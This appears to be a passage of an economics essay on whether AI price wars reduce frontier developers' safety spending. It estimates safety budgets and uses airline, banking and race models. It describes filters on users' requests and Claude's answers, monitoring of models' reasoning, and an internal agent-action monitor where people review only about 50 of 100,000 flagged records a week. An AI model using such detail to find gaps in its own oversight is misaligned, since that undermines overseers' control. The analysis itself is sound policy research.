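Google can also benefit from its models without charging much for them. It builds Gemini into Search, Android and its office software, and could accept almost no margin on tokens if Gemini kept people using its other products. It also trains and serves Gemini on chips of its own design, which Sacra points out can make serving cheaper.

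Google would not gain from ruining Anthropic. It owns shares in the company and has sold it at least $121.3 billion of future computing. If a price war left Anthropic unable to pay, Google would lose a customer and part of its investment.

Competition from cheap models may push token prices down a long way without much reducing the profits that Google and Meta could spend on safety work, because both companies also earn advertising income. They may not spend that income on safety, however.

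### Are models becoming commodities?

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same no matter who sells it, like wheat of a given grade, so its sellers earn little rent. If AI models are becoming commodities, frontier developers' rents will not last.

Customers have more sellers to choose from. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every company's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from a market split evenly between two companies to one split evenly among five. According to Du, competition began to drive prices down faster in May 2024, the month of the Chinese price war.

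Some customers say they are ready to leave. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Sacra reports that many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new model comes out.

In 2025, closed developers hardly ever changed the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. But in July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% about a month after releasing it.

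The evidence for lasting pricing power comes mostly from customers' choices between models. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open models cost 87% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December as popular new closed models drew customers away. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took nearly all its early use from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from OpenAI's or Google's models. Customers seem to have regarded Claude as a different product, not a more expensive version of its competitors.

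Customers kept moving to better models. Although the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen sharply, the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million throughout 2025. Developers that sold the newest models could therefore keep charging about as much per token as before.

*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, July 2026) cited pricing power and gross margins among Anthropic's advantages. Its profit forecast was roughly right if the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations is left out, which turns the operating loss into a $1.4 billion profit. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving the models and depend on borrowed money. That doesn't fit Zhipu or MiniMax, whose sales covered their direct costs in the first half of the year, but it may be true of other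 sellers.

Anthropic cancelled its planned price increase for Sonnet 5, which is evidence against another claim about pricing power. 华尔街见闻 had argued in July that Anthropic's business customers cared about reliability and safety and would buy no less if prices rose by 75%. It proposed the planned increase as a test, because going ahead with it would show that Anthropic did not need to follow OpenAI's price cuts.

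Older and smaller models already sell much like commodities, as the price cuts of 80% to 90% for Luna and Haiku suggest. The best models still command a large premium, but each keeps it only briefly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a developer that stopped improving its models would soon lose most of its premium.

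This limits how much of a leading developer's excess profit is free for other uses. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion, or 40% of its revenue, on computing that did not serve customers, much of it presumably to build its next models. Spending that money on longer testing or safety research instead would have meant giving up part of the lead that earned it. A price war would leave less money for both new models and safety work.

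### Losses so far and losses that investors fear

Falling prices have cut profits only modestly so far. They reduced Anthropic's adjusted margin by about three percentage points in one quarter, assuming its customers would have bought the same number of tokens at the old prices. OpenAI's margin improved. The pressure on Anthropic also seems to have come mainly from OpenAI, since Anthropic's largest price cuts followed or coincided with OpenAI's. Cheap open models may have pushed both companies to cut prices, but the companies' accounts don't show how much.

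The larger danger is costs that the companies cannot easily reduce. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts and other commitments in the year from October 2026, according to Sacra. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion. Revenue is growing fast enough that next year's total should be well above that, and Sacra estimates that it had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. But the payments would stay the same if prices fell and usage did not rise enough to make up for it. Kahn warns that slower demand would squeeze Anthropic's margins for this reason.

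Investors have also paid for profits that don't exist yet. Peterson calculated the revenue Anthropic would need in the tenth year of his forecast for all its future cash, discounted at 15% a year, to be worth its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. He assumed that revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years and that the share of it left as cash, after all costs and investment, rises from −10% to a mature level.

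| Mature cash margin | Revenue Anthropic needs in year ten |
|---|---|
| 40% | $879 billion |
| 25% | $1,469 billion |

If competition held the mature margin to 25% instead of 40%, Anthropic would need about two thirds more revenue to be worth the same. Around three quarters of the value in the 25% case comes from cash generated after the tenth year, so that value depends on the company still having pricing power in the late 2030s. With a 40% margin and a 10% discount rate, the required revenue falls to $386 billion. Peterson calculates what the valuation requires and doesn't claim that investors used these assumptions.

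OpenAI privately told investors that it expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Peterson cites. If investors concluded from falling prices that the later profits would not arrive, OpenAI would have to cut its spending long before Anthropic did.

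## What does safety work cost, and what money pays for it?

No frontier developer publishes a safety budget. Public figures and a few assumptions suggest that Anthropic spends about $2.4 billion a year on safety work, or 3.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

| Item | Rough cost a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for safety research | $1.7 billion | Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 |
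| Safety staff | $0.5 billion | Assumes 500 people at $1 million each, including shares |
| Filters on requests and answers | $0.1 billion | Adds about 1% to serving cost |
| Outside evaluators | $0.05 billion | Assumes 100 people at $500,000 each |

The total leaves out the sales a developer loses by releasing a model later and by turning customers away. Those losses could be larger than everything in the table.

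### Research computing and staff

Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. If a little over a quarter of that served customers, as in the first half of the year, about $7.2 billion went to research. Six percent of that is about $430 million a quarter, or $1.7 billion a year.

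One week may not be typical, since the share would drop during any large training run. The share of computing also understates the effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026; roughly, "Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research") reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model.

The figure also depends on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their computing and let an outside auditor check it. Under the proposal, any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could do both, so a company with a looser definition could report a much larger safety share without changing its work. The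 paper lists this kind of misclassification among the ways a company could cheat.

Their invented example of a disclosure gives 64% of all computing to capabilities research and 4% to other research. Other research therefore gets 6% of research computing, the same as Anthropic's estimate, so they may have based the example on it.

There is no reliable public count of safety staff at any frontier developer. The table assumes 500, which would be a little under a tenth of Anthropic's employees.

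### Testing before release

Outside evaluators cost little compared with the rest of safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that now examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives no costs, but even 100 well-paid assessors would cost Anthropic about seven hours of revenue.

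Delaying a release costs more. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each extra week of testing would cost $130 million in revenue, or about $110 million after serving costs. Four extra weeks would cost about $440 million, as much as a quarter's computing for safety research.

The 10% is an assumption, and the loss could be much larger if a rival released a better model during those weeks. It could also be close to zero, because some tests run alongside other work and don't delay the release.

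In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). It also put its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Another was that on August 7 Astra, then unreleased, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out what its own safety rules call a "critical" level of cyber risk.

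The pause delayed OpenAI but probably cost it little money, because the company ran smaller training jobs and tests of its safeguards in the meantime.

### Safeguards that run on every request

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the safeguards with the best public cost figures. These filters screen what users ask and what Claude answers, mainly to stop people from extracting instructions for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes a list of what is and isn't allowed, called a "constitution", uses a model to generate thousands of examples of each, and trains the filters on them.

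In the first version, one filter read the request and another read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests, even though Anthropic built them from a smaller model to save money. They also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

The later version costs far less, mainly because it no longer runs an expensive filter on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that uses a linear probe, a very simple calculation on the activity inside Claude as it writes its answer. Claude produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer together.

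An invented example shows why this saves so much:

added cost = cost of first stage + share sent on × cost of second stage

If a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of every request and sends 4% of requests to a second filter, which adds 25% to the cost of each request it checks, the total added cost is 0.1% + 4% × 25% = 1.1%.

Anthropic's filtering system costs a fortieth as much to run as a single classifier that reads every whole exchange, and Anthropic puts the added computing cost at about 1%. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers trying to break the filters also found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in this system than in the others they tested.

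Adding 23.7% to Anthropic's $2.4 billion serving bill for the first half of 2026 would cost about $570 million, or 3.5% of revenue, which is enough to matter in a price war. Adding 1% would cost $24 million, which would hardly matter. The reduction from 23.7% to 1% is the clearest case of researchers lowering the alignment tax, as Christiano hoped they would.

New safeguards can still be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass that cost on to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and the length of that reasoning may help explain the cost. OpenAI may well find a cheaper method, as Anthropic did, but it has to pay the full cost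 until then.

Filtering customers' requests is only part of the cost of safety work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sealed-off environments for models still in research and close monitoring of models its own staff use. Anthropic runs a system that checks its internal AI agents' actions before they take them. In August 2026 the system reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Neither company has published what its internal monitoring costs in dollars.

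### Customers a developer could turn away

Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue.

Anthropic received this money, so the figure is a rough upper limit on what strict enforcement might have cost, not a measure of revenue it refused. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports the company's warning that tighter enforcement could slow its growth.

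For the third quarter alone, the same percentages come to between $850 million and $1.2 billion. Enforcing its rules completely could therefore have cost Anthropic more than the $600 million in revenue that it lost to lower prices and discounts that quarter.

The real loss would probably be smaller. Some customers would change their behaviour and stay. Some may have broken the rules in only a small part of their work. Anthropic would also need less of the expensive short-term computing it rented during the quarter.

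It is also unclear how much of this revenue is related to safety. Breaking commercial terms could mean reselling access or sharing an account, which costs Anthropic money but endangers nobody. The distillation campaigns Anthropic described in February would account for very little of the revenue, because the answers cost so little to collect.

This item is the most directly exposed to competition. A company with a comfortable profit can afford to suspend a large customer that might be doing something dangerous, but one about to miss its revenue target has a reason to investigate for another month before suspending anyone.

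### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the only large public pledge of resources for safety by a frontier developer. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, would work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

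Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with its work, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would have been 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

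The team was competing for chips with ChatGPT and the training of new models, and OpenAI's leaders gave priority to those. A lack of money doesn't explain this. Microsoft had agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI six months before the pledge, and cheap rivals were not yet a serious threat. More profit would have helped the team only if OpenAI had spent it on chips and given the team some of them.

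### Who pays when a developer loses money?

Investors paid for safety work at Anthropic long before customers did. The company had almost nothing to sell when it raised its first $124 million in 2021 from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on the dangers of AI. Sacra writes that the money paid for early research into reliable and steerable AI systems.

Anthropic's financial position is now much stronger. At the end of September 2026, it had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Its operations brought in more cash than they used over the first nine months of the year, so customers now cover its running costs, including safety work, and the investors' money is a reserve.

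Such a reserve could pay for a safety budget of $2.4 billion a year for more than 50 years. But Anthropic also needs the money for other things, including the $69.8 billion it has to pay within a year under its existing contracts. The safety budget is only 3.4% of that sum, so cutting safety work would do very little to help if Anthropic ran short of cash.

OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so investors are paying for its safety work and much of its other spending.

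Capital can therefore replace profit, but investors expect something in return. Tallinn and some other early backers were particularly interested in AI safety. The investors in Anthropic's latest rounds include sovereign wealth funds and large asset managers, which have to answer to their own clients for their returns. After Anthropic lists its shares, any shareholder can sell on the day it announces a costly delay. The founders' voting control and the company's status as a public benefit corporation limit what unhappy shareholders can do, but a lower share price would still make raising money more expensive.

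### Where would an extra dollar go?

Lower prices reduce funding for safety work only if some of the lost profit would have gone to it. If Anthropic had kept the $600 million it lost to lower prices, spent all of it on research computing and divided it as it did that week in July, safety would have received $36 million. That is about 8% of the estimated quarterly spending on computing for safety research.

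The true effect could be larger or smaller. Anthropic may decide how much safety work a model needs and spend whatever is left on training, so that any lost profit would reduce only training. Or it may treat safety as the flexible part of its budget and cut that first. Outsiders would need to see how the safety share changed as profits rose and fell to tell which is closer, and Anthropic has published only one week of data.

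There is some indirect evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this will want to put most of any extra money into capabilities research. He also notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone.

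The events at OpenAI in August 2026 are the best evidence that spending on safety doesn't simply follow profit. On August 18 the company announced the pause and the new monitoring, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety. Three days later OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. So it increased its safety spending while it was losing billions of dollars and fighting a price war. Its view of the danger had changed after one of its tests ended in a real break-in.

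OpenAI could do both because investors were still willing to cover its losses, so this case doesn't show what the company would do if they stopped.

### Money, computing power, people or time

A lack of money doesn't seem to limit safety work at Anthropic. Doubling the estimated safety budget would cost another $2.4 billion a year, and the company's adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter alone.

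Computing power is harder to spare, because Anthropic is already paying extra to rent machines at short notice and every chip used for safety is a chip that can't train the next model. It is possible to estimate how much progress this would cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

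If Anthropic raised safety's share of research computing from 6% to 12%, the share left for everything else would fall from 94% to 88%. Progress would then slow by 2.9%, which is 1 − (88 ÷ 94)^0.45.

| Safety's share of research computing | Loss of speed on everything else | Days of progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (July 2026) | none | none |
| 12% | 2.9% | 11 |
| 20% | 7.0% | 26 |

Even at 20%, the share OpenAI once promised, Anthropic would lose less than a month of progress a year. Its lead over open-weight models is about four months, so it could accept this loss for a year and still be ahead of them. But it might well fall behind OpenAI, since the two companies released competing models on the same day in September. The estimate covers only software improvements, not the benefit of training a bigger model, so the real loss could be greater.

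If safety research works in a similar way, the same model suggests that doubling the number of researchers without adding computing would raise output by 46%, while doubling computing alone would raise it by 37%. Tadepalli says that "compute without researchers has nothing worth running". If safety research needs less computing than other research, as Anthropic says, researchers probably matter more than these figures imply.

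Skilled safety staff are hard to hire quickly. A developer can offer higher pay, but it will often hire from another developer's safety team, which moves safety work between companies without adding to the total.

Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work for further checks each week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, IT之家 reports. If each record took half an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,250 full-time reviewers. At $200,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year, about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue. The company could afford this, so presumably it either thinks most of the flagged records are not worth a person's time or can't find enough people who would recognise a problem.

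AI may ease the shortage of people. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude becomes equally good at safety research, a developer could use computing power to do the work of safety researchers, and the share of its chips that it sets aside for safety would matter even more.

That would do less to relieve the shortage of time. Some tests can start only when a model is finished, and some problems appear only after people have used it for weeks. The faster a company improves its models, the less time it has to study each one before the next is ready. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together, which suggests it sees the current division of resources as partly a result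 of competition between developers.

Money limits safety work much more at low-cost developers. A safety budget like the one estimated for Anthropic would be more than nine times what MiniMax spent on all its research and development in 2025. Some safety costs, such as running filters, are lower when a company sells less, but testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes about as much work for a thousand customers as for a million.

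## Does lower profit make companies less careful?

AI developers publish too little about their spending for outsiders to see whether they cut safety work when profits fall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from many countries, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It relied on economic theory and research in other fields, where companies in highly competitive markets tend to spend too little on safety if fixed costs are high, each additional sale costs little and products gain value as more people use them.

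Economists have used the long records of two older industries to study whether less profitable airlines have more accidents and whether banks take more risks when they have less to lose. No industry has a similar record of companies racing for a prize like the one AI developers are pursuing, so the argument that smaller profits would slow the race depends mostly on mathematical models.

### Airline profits and accidents

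The management scholars Richard Cyert and James March developed the idea of organisational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Companies build up slack in good years, when managers approve projects they would reject if money were tight, and cut those projects first in bad years. Safety work is easy to cut if managers see it as slack, because postponing a repair saves money today and usually causes no accident.

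Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this pattern in the records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the year before, because an accident itself reduces profit in the year it happens. Her model was

expected accidents = number of flights × e^(b × last year's margin + other factors)

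The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, and the year, since flying became much safer over the period.

Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in her data, could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so we can't quite rule out chance. But the effect grew, and the estimate became more precise, when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it unlikely that the link arose only because some airlines had managers who were better at both profits and safety.

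The effect depended heavily on the airline's size. The table shows what Rose's estimates imply for a fall of ten percentage points in an airline's margin. Incidents are dangerous events that cause no serious injury or damage, and they were about 30 times as common as accidents.

| Airline size | Change in accidents | Change in reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +32% | +52% |
| Medium | +20% | +31% |
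| Large | +7% (statistically no different from zero) | −7% |

Even the small airlines in this sample were among the larger ones in the country, because Rose left out commuter carriers. The accident records alone were too sparse to prove that the size groups differed, but the incident records did show a difference. Airlines partly decide what counts as an incident, so profitable large airlines may have reported more incidents because they were more careful.

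Rose suggested that large airlines could raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American safety regulator, watched them more closely. Smaller airlines would then have been freer to cut safety spending in a bad year.

The closest parallel to an AI price war came after 1978, when the US government stopped controlling air fares. In a separate survey, Rose describes the fear that the good safety record of American jets had depended on those controls. Airlines tended to have more accidents after less profitable years, yet her 1990 study found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. One likely reason is that the safety rules stayed in force. AI developers have no equally strict inspector to stop them from cutting safety work.

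Later research complicates the link between profits and safety. Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, drew on the behavioural theory of the firm to study 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). He measured how far each airline's profit was from its target. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline missed or beat its target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines in serious financial trouble were therefore safer than airlines that had almost met their target.

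This makes sense if managers cut corners when doing so could help them reach a profit target. An airline just short of its target can reach it by postponing some maintenance, but one far short would miss it anyway. Rose fitted a relationship in which risk could only rise or only fall with profit, so she could not have detected a peak in the middle.

AI developers could face the same temptation. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $570 million. If a new model raised revenue by 10%, releasing it four weeks earlier would be worth about $440 million to the company. A shortcut like that could turn a disappointing quarter into a respectable one, and listed companies have to report their results every quarter.

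The airline results probably overstate how much extra profit would improve safety in AI. Airlines improve safety largely by spending money on mechanics, training and newer aircraft, while AI developers are often short of time and computing power. A crash also kills the airline's own customers and crew and destroys its aircraft. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers have reasons to punish a dangerous airline. Strangers harmed by an AI model have less power over its developer.

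A loss also means something different for an AI developer than for an airline, because investors have covered AI developers' losses for years. The developers most like a struggling small airline are those that could soon run out of funding, such as Zhipu.

### Banks with less to lose

A company with plenty of money might still take a dangerous shortcut if it had little to lose. Suppose that a shortcut is worth g today but adds to the chance that the company will be ruined. A company that cares only about profit resists it if

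g < added chance of ruin × value of future profits

The value of future profits depends on a discount factor, which is how much a dollar next year is worth today. With a yearly profit of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, future profits are worth 10 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90. If a shortcut is worth 3 but adds a 5% chance of ruin, the expected loss is 4.5, so the company avoids it. If competition cuts the yearly profit to 4, future profits are worth 36 and the expected loss falls to 1.8, so the company takes the shortcut.

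Bank economists call the value of those future profits the franchise value or charter value, because a bank that fails loses its licence to operate. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models how competition could erode this value. In the model, banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, then choose between safe loans and a gamble. The gamble pays less on average but more if it succeeds. If it fails, the regulator closes the bank and a deposit insurer repays the customers.

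A hypothetical bank with 100 in deposits illustrates the effect. Its safe loans return 8%. Its risky loans return 16% 80% of the time and lose 30% otherwise, for an average return of 6.8%. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| | Bank pays depositors 3 | Bank pays depositors 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from safe loans | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected profit this year from the gamble | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Gain this year from gambling | 5.4 | 6.0 |
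| Value of future profits | 45.0 | 18.0 |
| Expected loss of future profits (20% chance of closure) | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Better choice for the bank | Safe loans | Gamble |

The loans are the same in both columns. Competition for deposits has halved the bank's margin and more, and gambling now pays.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that a safety rule can backfire. Regulators require banks to put some of their owners' money at risk, which gives the owners more reason to be careful. But this money is expensive, so the requirement lowers future profits and gives the bank less to protect. In the model, a bank that cares enough about the future becomes more inclined to gamble. A costly safety rule for AI could similarly reduce the profits that make a developer want to avoid ruin.

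The best-known evidence for the theory comes from American banks. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether competition had reduced banks' charter values and so led them to buy riskier assets and hold less capital. Hellmann and colleagues report that Keeley found a direct relationship between the reforms that increased competition, the fall in charter values and the bank failures of the 1980s. The United States had also abolished its limits on deposit interest rates before the savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion.

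The effect of lower profits is hard to isolate because governments often let banks make new kinds of investment just as their profits fell. Hellmann and colleagues describe this in East Asia, where banks lost profits and could gamble in new ways, while supervision failed to keep up.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and argued that less competition could make banks riskier. Banks with few rivals can charge more for loans. Borrowers who owe more interest are more likely to go bankrupt, and they have more reason to take risks with the borrowed money. An earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), complained that the older theory had led regulators to encourage mergers as a cure for instability.

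*Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* shows that Boyd and De Nicolò's result reverses if banks can change which loans they make. Banks with safer borrowers switch to riskier lending, and because competition has also reduced their franchise value, the switch more than cancels the benefit. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò, however, found no evidence of a trade-off between competition and stability. In a model by the economist Arping, banks with thin margins may take fewer risks because failure is closer, yet still fail more often because they have less of a cushion against losses.

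Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2026) found that when falling interest rates reduce margins, banks in competitive markets take more risks, while banks in monopolistic markets take fewer. Research on banks therefore supports franchise value as one of several real influences on risk-taking, but gives no reliable estimate of its strength.

The companies that build products on a developer's model are roughly AI's equivalent of Boyd and de Nicoló's borrowers. In Tsoy's analysis, competition among these companies generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Cheaper tokens would also let them serve more customers, and his equations imply that each reduction in accident costs would then be worth more to them. These results apply to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

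### What does an AI developer have to lose?

A developer can have a large franchise value without making a profit, because franchise value includes the profits investors expect in the future. Anthropic lost money in the first quarter of 2026, yet investors valued it at $965 billion in May.

That makes the deterrent strong against shortcuts that could ruin the company. If skipping four weeks of testing gained Anthropic's owners $440 million, they would still lose on average if it added more than about a one in 2,200 chance of losing the whole $965 billion. If cheap rivals reduced the company's value by 60%, to $386 billion, that threshold would rise to about one in 880, so the owners would accept a risk two and a half times as large. But even a 1% chance of ruin would cost them, on average, almost nine times what they gained from the shortcut.

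The deterrent is much weaker if a disaster would mostly harm other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Suppose the shortcut adds a 1% chance of a disaster, and the chance that such a disaster ruins the developer varies:

| Share of disasters that ruin the developer | Added chance of ruin | At $965 billion | At $386 billion |
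|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5 | 0.20% | Tests for longer | Tests for longer |
| One in 15 | 0.07% | Tests for longer | Takes the shortcut |
| One in 50 | 0.02% | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |

Cheap rivals change the decision only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the developer would take the shortcut even at the company's present value, and liability law that made it pay for the harm would do more good than higher profits. The calculation assumes that managers know the risks, but nobody can measure a 0.07% chance of ruin.

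A careless developer is more likely to lose customers than to be ruined. The 2025 edition of the report notes that a risky release could damage a developer's reputation enough to outweigh the short-term gain. Competition may increase this risk, because customers who lose confidence in a developer can leave more easily when a cheap alternative is available.

The deterrent can also fail for the largest disasters. If a catastrophe would destroy every company no matter who caused it, a developer that holds back can still lose everything because a rival went ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and all the players share the catastrophe. In this model, the players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe is, so having more profit to protect would not make them more careful.

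### Would a smaller prize slow the race?

Economists often describe a race as a contest in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Effort here means whatever a company spends to win. Each company adds effort until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. If there are n equal rivals and the prize is worth V, each spends

effort = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

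If four rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75. If cheap models reduce the prize to 40, each spends 7.5, so the race slows in proportion to the prize.

*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, similarly concludes that a dominant developer with highly concentrated rents has a stronger incentive to expand its computing power. When two developers compete, revenue can grow more slowly as both scale up, which weakens that incentive.

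Lower expected profits would also reduce the money available for racing. Developers spend far more on capabilities than on safety, so most of any cut would fall on capabilities. If a developer halved its research computing and kept the same number of researchers, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would slow by about 27%. Safety researchers would also have less computing, but more time to study each model.

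Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much of the rush comes from the prize. He modelled three developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. In the model, if they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made all three put the same, smaller share of computing into research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

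Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap if it is removed first, and 65% on average across both possible orders of removal. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. But Gan chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that racing developers would put half their computing into research. The prize's large share of the gap therefore partly reflects his assumptions that developers race that hard and that the contest is the reason. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes them as illustrations.

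His paper makes an unusual case for openness. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would face all the danger its own research added. They would then slow to the coordinated pace. Today's open-weight models fall far short of this ideal, because they trail the frontier by months and their developers keep some research private. A leader can still get ahead by keeping its own work secret.

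### A smaller prize with an extra competitor

An open-weight rival may shrink the prize and join the race for it. In the contest formula, the companies' total effort is V × (n − 1) ÷ n, where V is the prize and n is the number of companies. Adding a fifth company raises total effort from 75% to 80% of the prize, so the newcomer slows the race overall if it shrinks the prize by more than about 6%.

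*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing teams cut safety. Each of n teams has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, these two effects balance at

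chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

Here µ is the range over which skill varies, and e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The formula gives no disasters when e × n is µ or less.

The danger therefore depends on the stake multiplied by the number of teams. If a fifth team joins four others, the danger falls only if the stake shrinks by more than 20%.

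A smaller commercial prize does not always mean a smaller e, because e compares the prize with what a disaster would destroy:

e = prize ÷ (prize + everything else the team would lose in a disaster)

If a team cares only about the prize, e is 1 whether the prize is 100 or 40. With µ at 1, four such teams face a 75% chance of disaster at either prize, and a fifth team raises it to 80%. Shrinking the prize helps only if the people in charge also value something else that a disaster would take from them, such as their own lives. The next table compares the two models with everything else valued at 60.

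| Rivals | Prize | Total effort in the contest | Chance of disaster in the race |
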